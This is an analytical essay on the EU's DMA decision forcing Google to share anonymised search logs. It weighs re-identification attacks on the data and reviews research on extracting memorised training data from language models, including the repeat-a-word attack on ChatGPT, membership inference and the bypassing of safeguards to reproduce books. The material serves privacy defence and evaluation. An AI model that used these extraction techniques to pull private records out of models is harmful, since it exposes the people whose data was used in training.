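They present these figures as a failure of anonymisation, because nearly half of the records have no exact duplicate. Their attacks separately test whether such a record can be traced to a person. The same figures are encouraging for competition, because rare queries survive in large numbers. The six months of data contain 873 million queries that occur only once.

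The Irish counts also allow a rough check on Google's 2024 dataset. From June to August 2026, Irish users typed 510 million queries that occurred only once and passed the Commission's filters. The European Economic Area has about 85 times as many people as Ireland. If people across the area search as the Irish do, they would produce more than 40 billion such queries in a quarter, compared with about 1.1 billion distinct queries in Google's file. Google's loss would then be around 97%, which is inside the redacted range and not far below Francis and Dewes' estimate. Some queries that occur once in Ireland will recur in other countries, which would lower the estimated loss. Counting the Irish queries that the Commission's filters removed would raise it.

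Those who measured the Commission's method had financial ties to one side or the other. The Commission paid Ted, and Alphabet paid the expenses of Sánchez and colleagues. The Commission's own figures also rest on data from Alphabet. The Commission asked for a week of Irish searches in March 2025, gained access in July, found inconsistencies, and received a new version in September.

### Alphabet's alternatives

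One of the two proposals Alphabet made during the proceedings, in March 2026, was to replace the general dataset with several smaller ones, each for a particular use. The Commission objected that Alphabet would decide which uses to support, and that rivals would have to reveal their plans to get a suitable file. Alphabet never developed the idea. It had some merit, since a crawler doesn't need the query text, and the Commission could have defined such files itself.

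Under the May proposal, a language model would replace each rare query with the most similar one that had passed the 30-user threshold, and attach a similarity score. Google would also apply three thresholds to the rest of the record:

- at least 1,000 users for each combination of region, device and language
- at least five signed-in users for each combination of the query with those details
- at least two users for each combination of a result's address with those details

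Exact durations would give way to labels such as "viewed" and "clicked", and there would be no mini-sessions.

The Commission's main objection was that the replacements change the meaning of queries. In its example, "bus from dundrum to red cow", a journey across Dublin, becomes "dundrum to red cow". The two queries have a similarity score of 0.97, although the new one no longer mentions a bus. Keeping the altered record does more damage than deleting it. If the person clicked on a bus timetable, the recipient would learn that people who type "dundrum to red cow" want a timetable, when many of them may want driving directions. The high score gives the recipient no reason to ignore the record.

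The letrozole query would lose detail in a similar way. If it became "letrozole side effects", the clicks of someone worried about sore knees would count towards the ranking of general pages about the drug, and the recipient would not learn that people ask about running.

Alphabet estimated from one week of Irish data that 20 to 30% of distinct queries would keep their original wording. The Commission calculated that the share would fall below 10% for 13 months of data from the whole European Economic Area. Much of this difference comes from the longer period, because new rare queries arrive every week, most of them typed by only one person, while a repeated query such as "weather ballina" still counts once.

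The Commission's longer period is a reasonable basis for comparison because it matches what a recipient could hold at one time. But the result makes Alphabet's method look worse than it would to someone reading the file record by record. If the 30-user threshold works as it does in the existing dataset, the 60 to 70% of searches that pass it would keep their wording. Most of these searches, though, are for popular queries, from which a rival learns least.

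The extra thresholds would remove much of the data attached to each query. The Commission calculated that, with daily releases, fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their region, device and language. Between 80 and 90% would lose the device, the language and any location more precise than the European Economic Area. Between 50 and 60% of result addresses would also be removed, and a rival needs those addresses to find pages missing from its index. The Commission was defending its own method and published these figures as ranges, with the exact values redacted. They describe a proposal that Google never put into practice.

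Alphabet's best argument is that its method doesn't depend on recognising personal details. Software might fail to spot "14 quern lane" as an address, but fewer than 30 people have typed the whole query, so the replacement removes the address anyway. The method also protects the deaf postman, whose question passes both filters that examine words separately. It protects people whom others search for by name too, though the Commission considers that protection unnecessary under the DMA. For a query such as "what's the weather in ballina for tomorrow morning", a replacement would also lose very little.

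Sánchez and colleagues suggest less drastic changes that neither side adopted. Google could delete only the words that make a query unique, swap words between similar queries, or replace several rare queries with one general one. For example, "streetlight broken 14 quern lane ballina" could become "streetlight broken ballina", which protects the resident and is still useful to a rival. Deleting words would not always work as well, because the other question is about "deaf" and "postman". The researchers did not measure how much data these methods would keep, and some could distort clicks as Alphabet's replacements do.

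All the published figures count queries, searches or addresses. None measures how the choice of filter affects the quality of a rival's results, although a search engine could test this by repeating the Cliqz experiment with each filter. More exact loss figures should be available once sharing begins, because Google will have to tell recipients every quarter what share of distinct queries and of searches each measure removed or changed, and how well its detection software performed.

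## Attacks on the European method

The Commission's method keeps most rare queries, so it protects people only if attackers can seldom trace such a query to the person who typed it. The Commission did not require the risk to be zero. It paid for an expert report that defines how much re-identification risk may remain once Google has altered the data, and it relies on contracts and audits to deal with that residual risk. According to PPC Land's account of the decision, the residual risk is too high if an attacker can do any of the following:

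- choose a particular person and have a significant chance of finding some of that person's searches, with high certainty that they are the right ones
- take a random record and have a significant chance of naming its author with high certainty
- name a large number of searchers, with high certainty, by fairly simple methods

The attacker might be the recipient, a malicious employee or an outsider. An employee looking up a neighbour needs only the targeted attack, while a product team that wants to add Google searches to its customer profiles needs the mass attack. Ted, who helped draw up the criteria, points out that the criteria allow a few traceable records, as long as these are a tiny share of the data or leave the attacker unsure.

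None of the criteria contains a number. A "significant" chance could mean 1% or 30%, and a "large number" could mean a thousand people or a million. Google and the Commission can therefore disagree about whether the same result means the method failed.

### Google's two-hour claim

On 27 April 2026, eleven days after the Commission published its draft, Google told a Politico newsletter that its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours and had matched some of them to sensitive details such as pregnancy. On 5 May the Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii took the warning to the Commission, as Foo (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Top Google scientist says EU data measures pose privacy risk for users*.

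According to The Next Web, the warning rests on the idea that anonymity is a matter of probability, which depends on the data, what the attacker already knows and the technique used to alter the data. So nobody can show that a method is safe just by reading its rules. Someone has to attack real data with real outside information. Google's team did this with search data that had been through the Commission's draft method, and named people within two hours. An attacker with more time, or with sources the team didn't think of, would presumably name more. Vassilvitskii therefore asked the Commission to adopt other safeguards.

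The reasoning is sound, and the Netflix case supports it. But a few successes show only that the chance of identifying someone is above zero. To estimate that chance, you would need to know how many records the team examined and how many of its guesses were wrong. Ted writes that Google mostly didn't check its identifications or say how certain it was of them.

Alphabet also argued that recipients are unusually well-informed attackers, because they run search engines and share many users with Google. Suppose the woman in Ballina types "letrozole side effects running" into a rival engine, dislikes the results and repeats the search on Google. If nobody else in the west of Ireland typed those words that day, the rival can match its own record, which may include her account name, to the one in Google's file. It then learns which pages she opened on Google and roughly how long she stayed. It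 doesn't learn about her illness this way, because it already had the query. If Google's record belongs to a mini-session, the rival also sees how she refined her search.

### The Commission's reply

Google's testing took much longer than two hours in total. PPC Land reports that Alphabet worked on one week of Irish search data for at least two months, with 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and enough computing power to need management approval. The Commission objected that the test modelled a large group of experts who already knew the dataset, had unlimited computing power and faced no safeguards. It cited a 2023 Google blog post that distinguishes a simulated attack on a whole system from a test of one component. The Commission argued that Google had tested only one component, which is useful for exploring worst cases but gives a partial picture.

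Some of this reply is weak. The Commission's criteria measure the risk that remains after the technical measures and before the contracts apply, so a test of those criteria should leave the contracts out. A company like OpenAI or Microsoft could plausibly assign a dozen engineers to such an attack, though Ted thinks Google put in more effort than any recipient realistically would. Language models have also reduced the labor this kind of work takes.

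The Commission's other objection is stronger. It found that none of Alphabet's examples met any of the three criteria. Alphabet had not started from a chosen person. Its examples were hand-picked worst cases, so they didn't show that an attacker could name the author of a random record. Alphabet also had not named people at scale.

Ted's account partly conflicts with that verdict. Ted writes that most of what Google found was compatible with the criteria, but that the Commission changed the method whenever an experiment suggested a risk above the permitted level. The changes included removing ad addresses and enlarging the regions and groups. If so, Google's tests exposed real faults in the April draft and made the method safer. The two-hour claim would then describe a method that has since changed, which is a good reason not to apply it to the July decision.

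### Names with addresses

Alphabet also reported that one week of data from the European Economic Area contained around 2,400 queries with both a name and an exact address. The Commission took this as evidence that such queries are exceedingly rare, and noted that nobody knew how many of the addresses were homes rather than, say, doctors' surgeries.

Based on the Irish search figures, people in the area make an estimated 15 billion searches a week, so 2,400 is roughly one in six million and would come to about 125,000 queries over a year. Alphabet counted them before applying the rule that more than 50 people must have typed each item, and that rule should remove nearly all home addresses that the software recognises. Many of the rest would come from someone looking up another person, and the DMA's anonymisation rule doesn't cover the person being looked up.

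The count also leaves out several kinds of risky query. Alphabet must have used software to search that much text, so it would have missed any address the software didn't recognise, and those are the ones most likely to get through the filter. The count would also exclude "Streetlight broken 14 quern lane ballina", which contains no name, as well as the race result with a bib number and the question about the deaf postman.

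### Can an attacker put the histories back together?

The Commission's two outside experts tested re-sessionisation, an attempt to link separated queries from the same person. This attack is the most likely to recreate the AOL case, because Thelma Arnold's searches identified her only in combination.

In one experiment, a language model searched queries from one combination of region, device and language for the most sensitive and identifiable material, and grouped them into 30,000 possible sessions. The experts reviewed the five most sensitive sessions by hand. Many of the model's groupings were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly allowed re-identification.

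Choosing the most sensitive sessions was sensible, but five is very few. If one in five such sessions exposed somebody, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of the five would have done so. The Commission adds that a real attacker couldn't tell which groupings were right. That is true of a stranger working only from the file, but less so of a former partner, who might recognise the details.

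The other experiment measured how often an attacker would link two queries correctly. The success rate depended on how many queries were in the group and how similar the two were in meaning. The experts scored this similarity, giving closer matches higher scores.

| How alike the queries are | Queries in the group | Chance that the link is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 5,000 | About 50% |
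| Very similar | 50,000 | 20% |
| On a similar topic (score of 0.3 to 0.7) | 1,000 | As low as 10% |

When queries were unrelated (scores below 0.3), the attacker did little better than random guessing. In a group of 5,000 queries, with five from each person, a random guess would be right about once in 1,250 attempts.

The first row corrects a mistake in the experts' report, which originally gave 20% for very similar queries in a group of 5,000. Alphabet noticed the mistake, and the Commission called it a clerical error for 50,000 and said the findings stood. But the July decision allows groups as small as 1,000 people, who would make about 5,000 searches a day at the rate the Irish figures imply. In groups that small, an attacker who links two near-identical queries would be right about half the time. About 95% of users are much better hidden because their groups are far larger. The remaining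 5% are millions of people, probably including many who speak a minority language or search on a tablet.

Linking near-identical queries usually reveals little, because "letrozole joint pain" adds almost nothing to "letrozole knee pain". The harmful links join a query that identifies someone to one that exposes something private. "Ballina 10k results bib 212" and "can i run on letrozole" both concern running, so they might well fall in the middle band. If only 10% of such links were correct, the rest would attach the drug to the wrong runner. Such links would be of little use to an advertiser, but a careless employer might believe one. However, 10% is the bottom of the range for similar topics, and the top matters more for privacy.

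Alphabet called the testing report conceptually and methodologically flawed, objecting that the experts concentrated on English queries and on linking searches made on the same day. Both objections have some merit. People who search in less common languages are in smaller groups, where linking is easier, and recipients may keep the data for 13 months, so they can compare searches from different days. Suppose one person searches most weeks for "quern lane tidy towns rota". If nobody else types those words, they link that person's searches as a user code would, and the records show which region the person was in each time. With luck, an attacker learns that somebody from Quern Lane spent a week in Dublin. This is a much smaller leak than the AOL histories, but the same-day experiments couldn't have detected it.

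The experts also had little time with the data. The Commission asked for it on 11 February, but they got working access only on 8 April, eight days before the Commission published the draft. The Commission blamed late replies and faults in Alphabet's cloud environment, which at one point had run out of accounts. Alphabet replied that it had never intended that environment for privacy testing, and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty. Either way, the Commission had much less time with the data to show that the method was safe than Alphabet had to break it.

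### What outside critics objected to

The public consultation on the April draft drew more than 140 responses. According to the decision, Alphabet had contacted more than 60 academics, think tanks and associations, and at least 30 of them then wrote to the Commission, mostly with similar views. Alphabet confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged each response on its merits, which is the right approach because most of the critics' technical objections can be checked without knowing who was paid, and the lobbying gives no reason to suspect any particular critic.

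The most detailed critique came from Lison and colleagues, who objected that the draft relied on rules of thumb. The draft tested each part of a record separately and never checked how many people had typed the same exact query with the same region, device and language. That number can easily be one, as it probably is for the deaf postman's question.

They also asked why the Commission chose a threshold of 50 for search data when the European Medicines Agency accepts a re-identification risk of 0.09 for clinical data, which corresponds to groups of 11. But the two numbers measure different things, because the agency's 11 people match on all the identifying attributes together, whereas the Commission applied its 50 to each item in a query separately. Fifty people can have typed each of the words "deaf", "postman" and "ballina" without any two of them having typed the same question.

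Lison and colleagues doubted that software could reliably find names in queries written in hundreds of languages. They also warned that the draft let Google decide what counts as a detector of personal details. A company that doesn't want to share its data could set its detectors to remove too much.

Alphabet made a similar objection about combinations of common words. The Commission replied that its method checks whole names and addresses as well as single words, and combines these checks with the other steps. This answers the objection for the address in the example, 14 Quern Lane, but not for the example of the postman.

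Security and privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik objected to the scale of the scheme in *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk*. He warned that an automated feed would expose individual searches to companies that users don't know and can't control. National security is a reasonable concern, since the shared data would include the searches of officials and soldiers, but the risk depends on how well an attacker could tell which searches are theirs.

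In TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, Josep Pujol of Brave, a browser company whose search engine competes with Google's, also said the data was not "provably anonymous" and would put hundreds of millions of people at severe risk. Brave could gain or lose from the sharing. It could apply for the data, but some of the companies that buy its search results might need them less if they could build their own engines with Google's data. Pujol is right that the data is not provably anonymous, but no method that keeps rare queries could meet that standard.

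Even supporters of data sharing wanted changes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) asked the Commission to sharpen its anonymisation framework. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sent comments on 5 May with a letter from its chair, Anu Talus, urging the Commission to adopt the suggestions (Talus, 2026). The Board also asked the Commission to evaluate the measures in practice and cautioned that they might not achieve anonymisation in other cases.

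The Board described the click data as highly unique, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*. For example, a person can click two of ten results in 90 ways, counting the order of the clicks. Sorting each visit into one of five ranges of duration raises that to 2,250 possible patterns, before counting scrolls or hovers.

An attacker must know part of a pattern to use it, and website operators know part of their visitors' patterns. Suppose a small patient forum had one visitor from Google on 3 March, who logged in under her own name. Anyone with both the forum's records and the shared file could look for a record with a click on the forum that day, and read the query that brought her there and the other pages she opened. This doesn't require linking any two searches. Alphabet's alternative would have removed some of these records,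 but the Commission's method has no threshold for the addresses of results.

### Does unique mean identifiable?

Some observers think the critics mistake rare data for data that identifies someone. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) argues this, and Francis and Dewes reach a similar conclusion from DuckDuckGo's logs, where identifiers very rarely appeared in a context that could expose the searcher.

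They are right about most queries. Nearly half of the Irish records that passed the Commission's filters are unique, but many people could have typed "letrozole side effects running". Linking that query to the woman in Ballina would require an outside source showing that she typed it, and anyone with that source would already know what she searched for.

A query can harm privacy when one part identifies the searcher and another part reveals something about them. If a post office manager comes across "can a deaf postman drive a school bus ballina", he can infer who probably typed it from "deaf postman ballina", and from the rest that one of his staff may be looking for another job. He can do this without an outside source that contains the whole query. Lison and colleagues would protect such searchers by requiring each whole record to be common to several users, but this would also remove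 or alter the harmless unique queries, which are far more numerous.

The privacy risk depends on how many queries contain both an identifying part and a revealing part, and nobody has published that figure for the final method. The number of unique records and the number of queries with names in them are both poor measures of this risk.

Woodway Assurance (2026) took a position between the two camps, announcing in Brussels on 18 November that Google's search data could count as anonymised but that the Commission's measures need an update to keep the privacy risk low. Woodway is a Canadian company that sells EviData, software that scores the re-identification risk of datasets (CanadianSME, *Woodway Assurance launches with EviData, the first-of-its-kind solution*). It therefore benefits when regulators rely on risk scores, and the weight of its finding depends on which attacker it assumed,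 which data it scored and who commissioned the work. Its conclusion is plausible because it implies that the method needs adjustment rather than replacement.

### What the July decision fixed

The Commission changed its method considerably between April and July. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head in its DMA* concludes that the contracts now serve more as a backstop for a smaller remaining risk.

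| Objection to the April draft | Change in July | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 50 users are too small | At least 1,000 signed-in users share each region, device type and language | About 5% of users are in groups smaller than 25,000 |
| Map cells of 3 km² are too precise | Regions of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people | Little |
| Ad addresses help to trace people | Google removes them | Clicks on ads stay in the data |
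| An automated feed makes misuse easy | No required feed, and a delay of at least seven days | New records still arrive in daily batches |
| Recipients can match the file to their own logs | They must keep it in a separate environment | The rule doesn't bind a thief |
| Google controls the detectors | It must use publicly available ones, justify its settings to the Commission and report their performance every quarter | Google still proposes the settings |
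| Common words can identify someone in combination | No direct change | The postman's question still passes |

The larger groups probably matter most. If each person makes five searches a day, a group of 50 produces about 250 queries a day, which one employee could read in a lunch break, while a group of 25,000 produces 125,000. The larger regions also help protect people from a neighbour or colleague, who could have narrowed the April data to a few streets.

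Removing ad addresses blocks a less obvious way to link a person's records. Some ads appear repeatedly across one person's searches, so two records that show the same unusual ad may well come from the same person.

These changes make it harder to link separate queries, but they do little when a single query reveals who wrote it. Protection for those queries depends on the detectors, the rare-word rule and the length limit. The Commission left the rare-word threshold at about 50.

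### Why the two sides' tests disagree

Google looked for the most identifiable records, while the Commission asked how well an attacker would do in general. Their findings can both be right for the same file. If one record in ten million exposes its author, 15 billion searches a week include 1,500 such records. A tester who reads 100,000 random records has about a 1% chance of seeing even one of them, and would reasonably report that the risk is tiny. But a team that searches the file for promising phrases could find several in an afternoon and reasonably say it had broken the method.

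The criteria don't specify which result counts. A risk of one in ten million is clearly acceptable for a random record, but it might not be for the mass attack, because 1,500 people a week is almost 80,000 a year. The answer depends on whether an attacker can pick out the exposed records without too many false matches. If software caught all 1,500 but also wrongly flagged one in a million of the rest, it would produce 15,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in eleven would be correct. An attacker who needs "high certainty" would have to check each one by hand, which supports the Commission's view that mass re-identification is impractical.

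False alarms are much less of a problem for an attacker looking for a particular person. A former partner knows the person's region, phone, language, street and illness, and searching the file for those details rules out most of the 15 billion records at once. Neither Google's examples nor the experts' two experiments started from a chosen person, which is the largest gap in the evidence from both sides. The targeted attack is the first of the Commission's criteria and the one an indiscreet employee would most naturally try.

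### A test that could settle it

A good test would first set numerical criteria, so that neither side can reinterpret the result afterwards. For example, it could allow an attacker to find the searches of at most one in 1,000 people they target, and define "high certainty" as being right nine times out of ten.

A few thousand volunteers in several countries would then let the testers compare their real search histories with the final dataset. Independent attackers would get the dataset, access to the web and the sort of facts about each volunteer that a colleague or relative would know. They would name the records they thought were the volunteer's and say how sure they were. The testers would use the real histories to check how often the attackers were right. To answer Alphabet's objections and the Board's, the test should include people who search in Maltese or Irish, cover several months,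 and run both with and without click data.

Volunteers alone couldn't measure very rare failures. If the attackers found none of 3,000 volunteers, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 458,000 people across the European Economic Area. The testers could also plant invented risky queries in the file. Suppose they plant 1,000, and the attackers find 200 of them and 60 genuine exposed records. If the planted queries are about as hard to find as the real ones, the attackers found about a fifth of the genuine records, so the file contains about 300. This method would allow a worst-case search like Google's to estimate how common the worst cases are. Someone would have to check the 60 genuine cases against Google's original logs, preferably under the supervision of a data protection authority, since Google has an interest in the result.

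Recipients can't run such a test, because their contracts forbid any attempt at re-identification. In June Alphabet proposed an advisory panel chosen by the Commission, 60 days to develop the method and 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused, because the law gave it six months to decide and reopening the case later to assess facts it already had would be an abuse of the procedure. Independent testing was a good idea, although Alphabet had an obvious interest in delay, and it is still possible. The Commission says it can reopen the case if new tests, including independent ones, change the facts. Google's deadline for finalising the dataset was November 2026, and deliveries can start in early 2027, so testers could attack the finished version before any recipient has a copy.

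## Experiments on what trained models remember

European recipients must keep Google's data in a locked environment, but they will train models on it and let the public use those models. If a model has stored some of the records, a stranger might extract them with ordinary queries, even if the data itself stays secure. Most evidence on this risk comes from language models that write text. Recipients mainly want models that rank pages, find pages or complete queries, so the findings apply only partly.

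### How a record can come back

In verbatim extraction, someone prompts a model until it outputs a piece of its training data. A completion model could give a stranger the runner's bib number this way.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tests whether the model was trained on it, usually by checking whether the model makes a smaller error on it than on similar records. In a hospital's data, membership alone may reveal an illness. In a search log without user codes, membership shows only that somebody typed those words, so it does harm mainly when the words help identify who typed them, as "jane murphy ballina letrozole" might. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that records a model has memorised are generally also easy to detect this way, though nobody had measured the exact relationship.

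A model can also reveal facts that no single record states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned language models on documents that gave the distances between known cities and an unnamed city identified only by a code number. The models could sometimes identify the city as Paris, although no document named it. They could combine the clues because every document used the same code, just as the reporters could combine Thelma Arnold's searches. The European method removes user codes, so a model would need another way to link one person's records, such as a rare phrase that person types every week.

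### Why repeated and unusual records are most at risk

Training slightly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on each example, so an example that appears ten times pushes the weights in the same direction ten times. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

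Most repetition in a search log is harmless because it comes from many people typing queries like "weather ballina". The danger is one person typing the same revealing query every morning. Once the user codes are removed, a recipient can't tell whether a repeated query came from many people or one.

Unusual records are at risk of being memorised because no other records contain the same information. Thousands of queries about running injuries help a model predict the next one, but no pattern predicts bib 212, so the model can reduce its error on that query only by memorising it. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) showed that memorisation can be useful. When data has a long tail, a single example may be the model's only evidence about a rare kind of case, and a model that doesn't memorise it will do worse on future cases of that kind. Competitors want Google's data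 largely for its long tail, so some of its value to them probably depends on memorisation.

Some of what a model stores has no such value. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), by Nicholas Carlini, Dawn Song and three colleagues, defines unintended memorisation as storing data that is irrelevant to the task and can't improve accuracy. The bib number fits that definition, but the letrozole query doesn't, since other people may ask the same question. A good defence would therefore remove only the bib number.

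Speakers of smaller languages may face more risk. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work on multilingual models which found that, among similar languages, those with less training data tend to show more memorisation. These speakers are already in the smaller groups under the European method.

### The early experiments

Carlini and colleagues tested for unintended memorisation by planting invented secrets, which they called canaries, in training data. They then measured how strongly the trained model preferred the planted secret to other secrets of the same form:

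exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the planted one)

Suppose someone plants the canary "ballina 10k results bib 734" in a log, and bib numbers run from 1 to 1,000. If the trained model ranks 734 as the most likely of the thousand, the exposure is about 10, and an attacker can recover the number by trying the model's first guess. If 734 ranks 500th, the exposure is 1. The exposure would average about 1.4 for a model that never saw the canary.

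The team also trained a small model on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The emails contained real credit card and Social Security numbers, and the team extracted three of ten such numbers from the model in under an hour.

The researchers' most relevant test for search involved Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails. With Google's help, they planted random phrases in its training data. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, meaning it was about 1,000 times likelier than a random phrase but still very unlikely to be suggested. That is reassuring for a completion model trained on billions of messages. However, Erick Galinkin's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* notes that the memorisation began early in training and was not linked to overfitting, so an operator can't prevent it just by stopping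 training sooner.

After the experiments with planted secrets, researchers recovered real training text from a published model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of passages. They picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, for instance because the model gave them unusually high probability, and confirmed that about 600 came from the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document.

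*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that chatbots could still leak training data after companies had trained them to answer as assistants, which had seemed to stop the leaks. Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began producing other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200. The attack made the model output training data about 150 times as often as in normal use, so tests with normal questions would have badly underestimated how much it had stored.

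The number of memorised passages a test finds also depends on how much text the model generates. The same team generated a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They found 591,475 distinct memorised passages and estimated that the model had memorised at least 3.6 million. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million.

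### What researchers know now

The largest models can store whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests on four commercial models, all since superseded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of a book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Famous books appear in training data many times, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model would remember a query typed once.

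Researchers have also become more careful about what counts as evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) revisits a test in which a model reproduced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. The researchers repeated the test successfully with Llama 2 13B, but it worked just as well with a quotation from the 2026 basketball finals, long after the model's training ended. Because the procedure could draw out text the model had never seen, its success with the Gretzky line was not evidence of memorization. The researchers recommend always comparing results on training text with results on similar text from outside the training data.

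This caution applies strongly to search queries, which are short and often predictable. A completion model can suggest "letrozole side effects" without having stored anybody's search.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits. The six months of Irish search data contain 873 million queries that occur only once, of about 29 characters each. At 1.5 bits per character, these come to about 38 billion bits, so the model could store at most a tenth of them, even if it learned nothing else. The data for the whole European Economic Area is about 85 times larger. A model of this size therefore can't memorize the whole log, but it doesn't memorize all records equally,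 and it may memorize the most unusual ones disproportionately.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in ordinary training text. At those rates, a model would memorise between 873,000 and 87 million of those Irish queries, but the estimates come from models trained to reproduce text, and rankers are not trained to do that.

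Membership inference has proved harder than extraction results might suggest. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini and colleagues trained many copies of a model, some with a given record and some without it, then checked which group's errors on that record were closer to the target model's. For a language model trained on Wikipedia, the attack detected 1.4% of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. At those rates, if one in 1,000 of an attacker's guessed queries were in the log, about one flag in 70 would be correct.

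In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of attack to models of up to a billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, the attack scored a random training record higher than a random outside record less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions for individual records were also unstable. A stranger attacking a search engine is even less likely to succeed, because they can't train dozens of copies of its model.

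### Rankers, retrievers and completion models

No one appears to have published an attempt to recover search records from a ranker or retriever trained on a search log, so any estimate of the risk has to rely on how each kind of model works and on tests of the most similar models.

| Model a recipient might train | What the public sees | How a record could come back |
|---|---|---|
| Completion or spelling model | Suggested text | The model suggests somebody's query |
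| Model that predicts the queries for a page | Usually nothing, since its text goes into the index | A page turns up for oddly specific words |
| Ranker | An ordered list of links | The order supports a guess the attacker already had |
| Retriever | The pages it finds | The pages found support a guess |

Completion models carry the most risk because they output text, and Smart Compose is the closest test of one. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) describes a test on a related kind of model, which suggests code. The tester feeds in a snippet one token at a time and notes where the true next token ranks in the model's list of suggestions. A second model learns which patterns of ranks indicate that the snippet was in the training data. It was right 84% of the time for an older type of model but had difficulty with larger, more recent ones. A tester who can make only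 a few requests can focus on the rarest tokens, which are easier to detect. The test needs only ranks, so an outsider could try it on any service that shows a list of suggestions.

Models that predict queries from pages deserve more attention than they get. Some search systems use them to index a page under words that people search for but the page doesn't contain. A click log is ideal training data because it pairs each query with a page. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) sets up a similar attack, in which a model is fine-tuned on pairs of prompts and responses, and the attacker uses a known response to try to recover the private prompt. For search, the attacker would give the model a page from a small patient forum and have it predict what people typed to reach it.

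A ranker would reveal much less. Suppose the postman in Ballina typed his question and clicked an obscure union page, and the ranker learned to put that page first. His manager could discover this only by typing nearly the same question, so he would already have to suspect what the postman had asked. Seeing the union page first might confirm his suspicion, but the page might also simply be a good match.

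Changes in results over time can reveal more than a single list. In *"You Might Also Like"*, Calandrino and colleagues (2011) tracked the public lists of related items on shopping and music sites. When they knew some of a customer's purchases, they could sometimes infer others from the items that moved up those lists at the same time. A search engine retrained daily on new data might leak in the same way, but the customers they studied had linked histories, while the European data links at most three queries in a row.

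### Defences that don't come with a guarantee

**Removing duplicates.** Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy. Search data is harder to deduplicate because a ranker needs to know how many people clicked each link. A recipient could cap the weight of each query, but the cap would treat thirty searches by one person the same as thirty searches by thirty people. Google could tell them apart before it deletes the user codes.

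A completion service can refuse to show any suggestion that matches a record. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) showed that small changes of style, such as capital letters, get text past such filters. A filter can also reveal what it blocks. If a service suggests every bib number except 212, a user might suspect that 212 appears in a record. European recipients face another difficulty because the filter needs a list of what to block, but they have to delete the data after 13 months.

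The reliable way to remove a record from a model is to retrain it without the record, which takes a lot of computation. Unlearning methods that need less computation adjust the weights until the model stops producing the text, but the model may still store it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits, a routine step for saving memory.

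Deleting risky records before training can put other records at risk. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) removed the records that were easiest to detect and retrained the model. Other records that had been safe then became easy to detect. The Commission's filter for rare words may have a similar effect, because the rarest queries that pass it become the outliers in the remaining data.

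### Training with noise

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model. The standard method repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, which is the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on it.
3. Shrink any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C, so that no example pushes harder than the rest.
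4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and update the weights.

For a batch of B examples with gradients g, the update follows

(1/B) × (Σ g × min(1, C/|g|) + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σC

Adding more noise (a larger σ) lowers epsilon but makes the model less accurate. Accuracy drops most on rare examples because the noise is the same size whether a thousand examples move the model in one direction or only one does.

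The best-known large test is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from scratch and released in September 2025. Its epsilon is at most 2 and its delta about 10^-10 for each stretch of 1,024 tokens. Google likened its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier and found no detectable memorisation. On a test of physical common sense with two possible answers, it scored 68%, against 74% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On trivia questions it scored 11%, against 40%. The noise did little harm to knowledge that many texts share but a lot to isolated facts. The ContinuousBench results for models trained with noise show a similar pattern.

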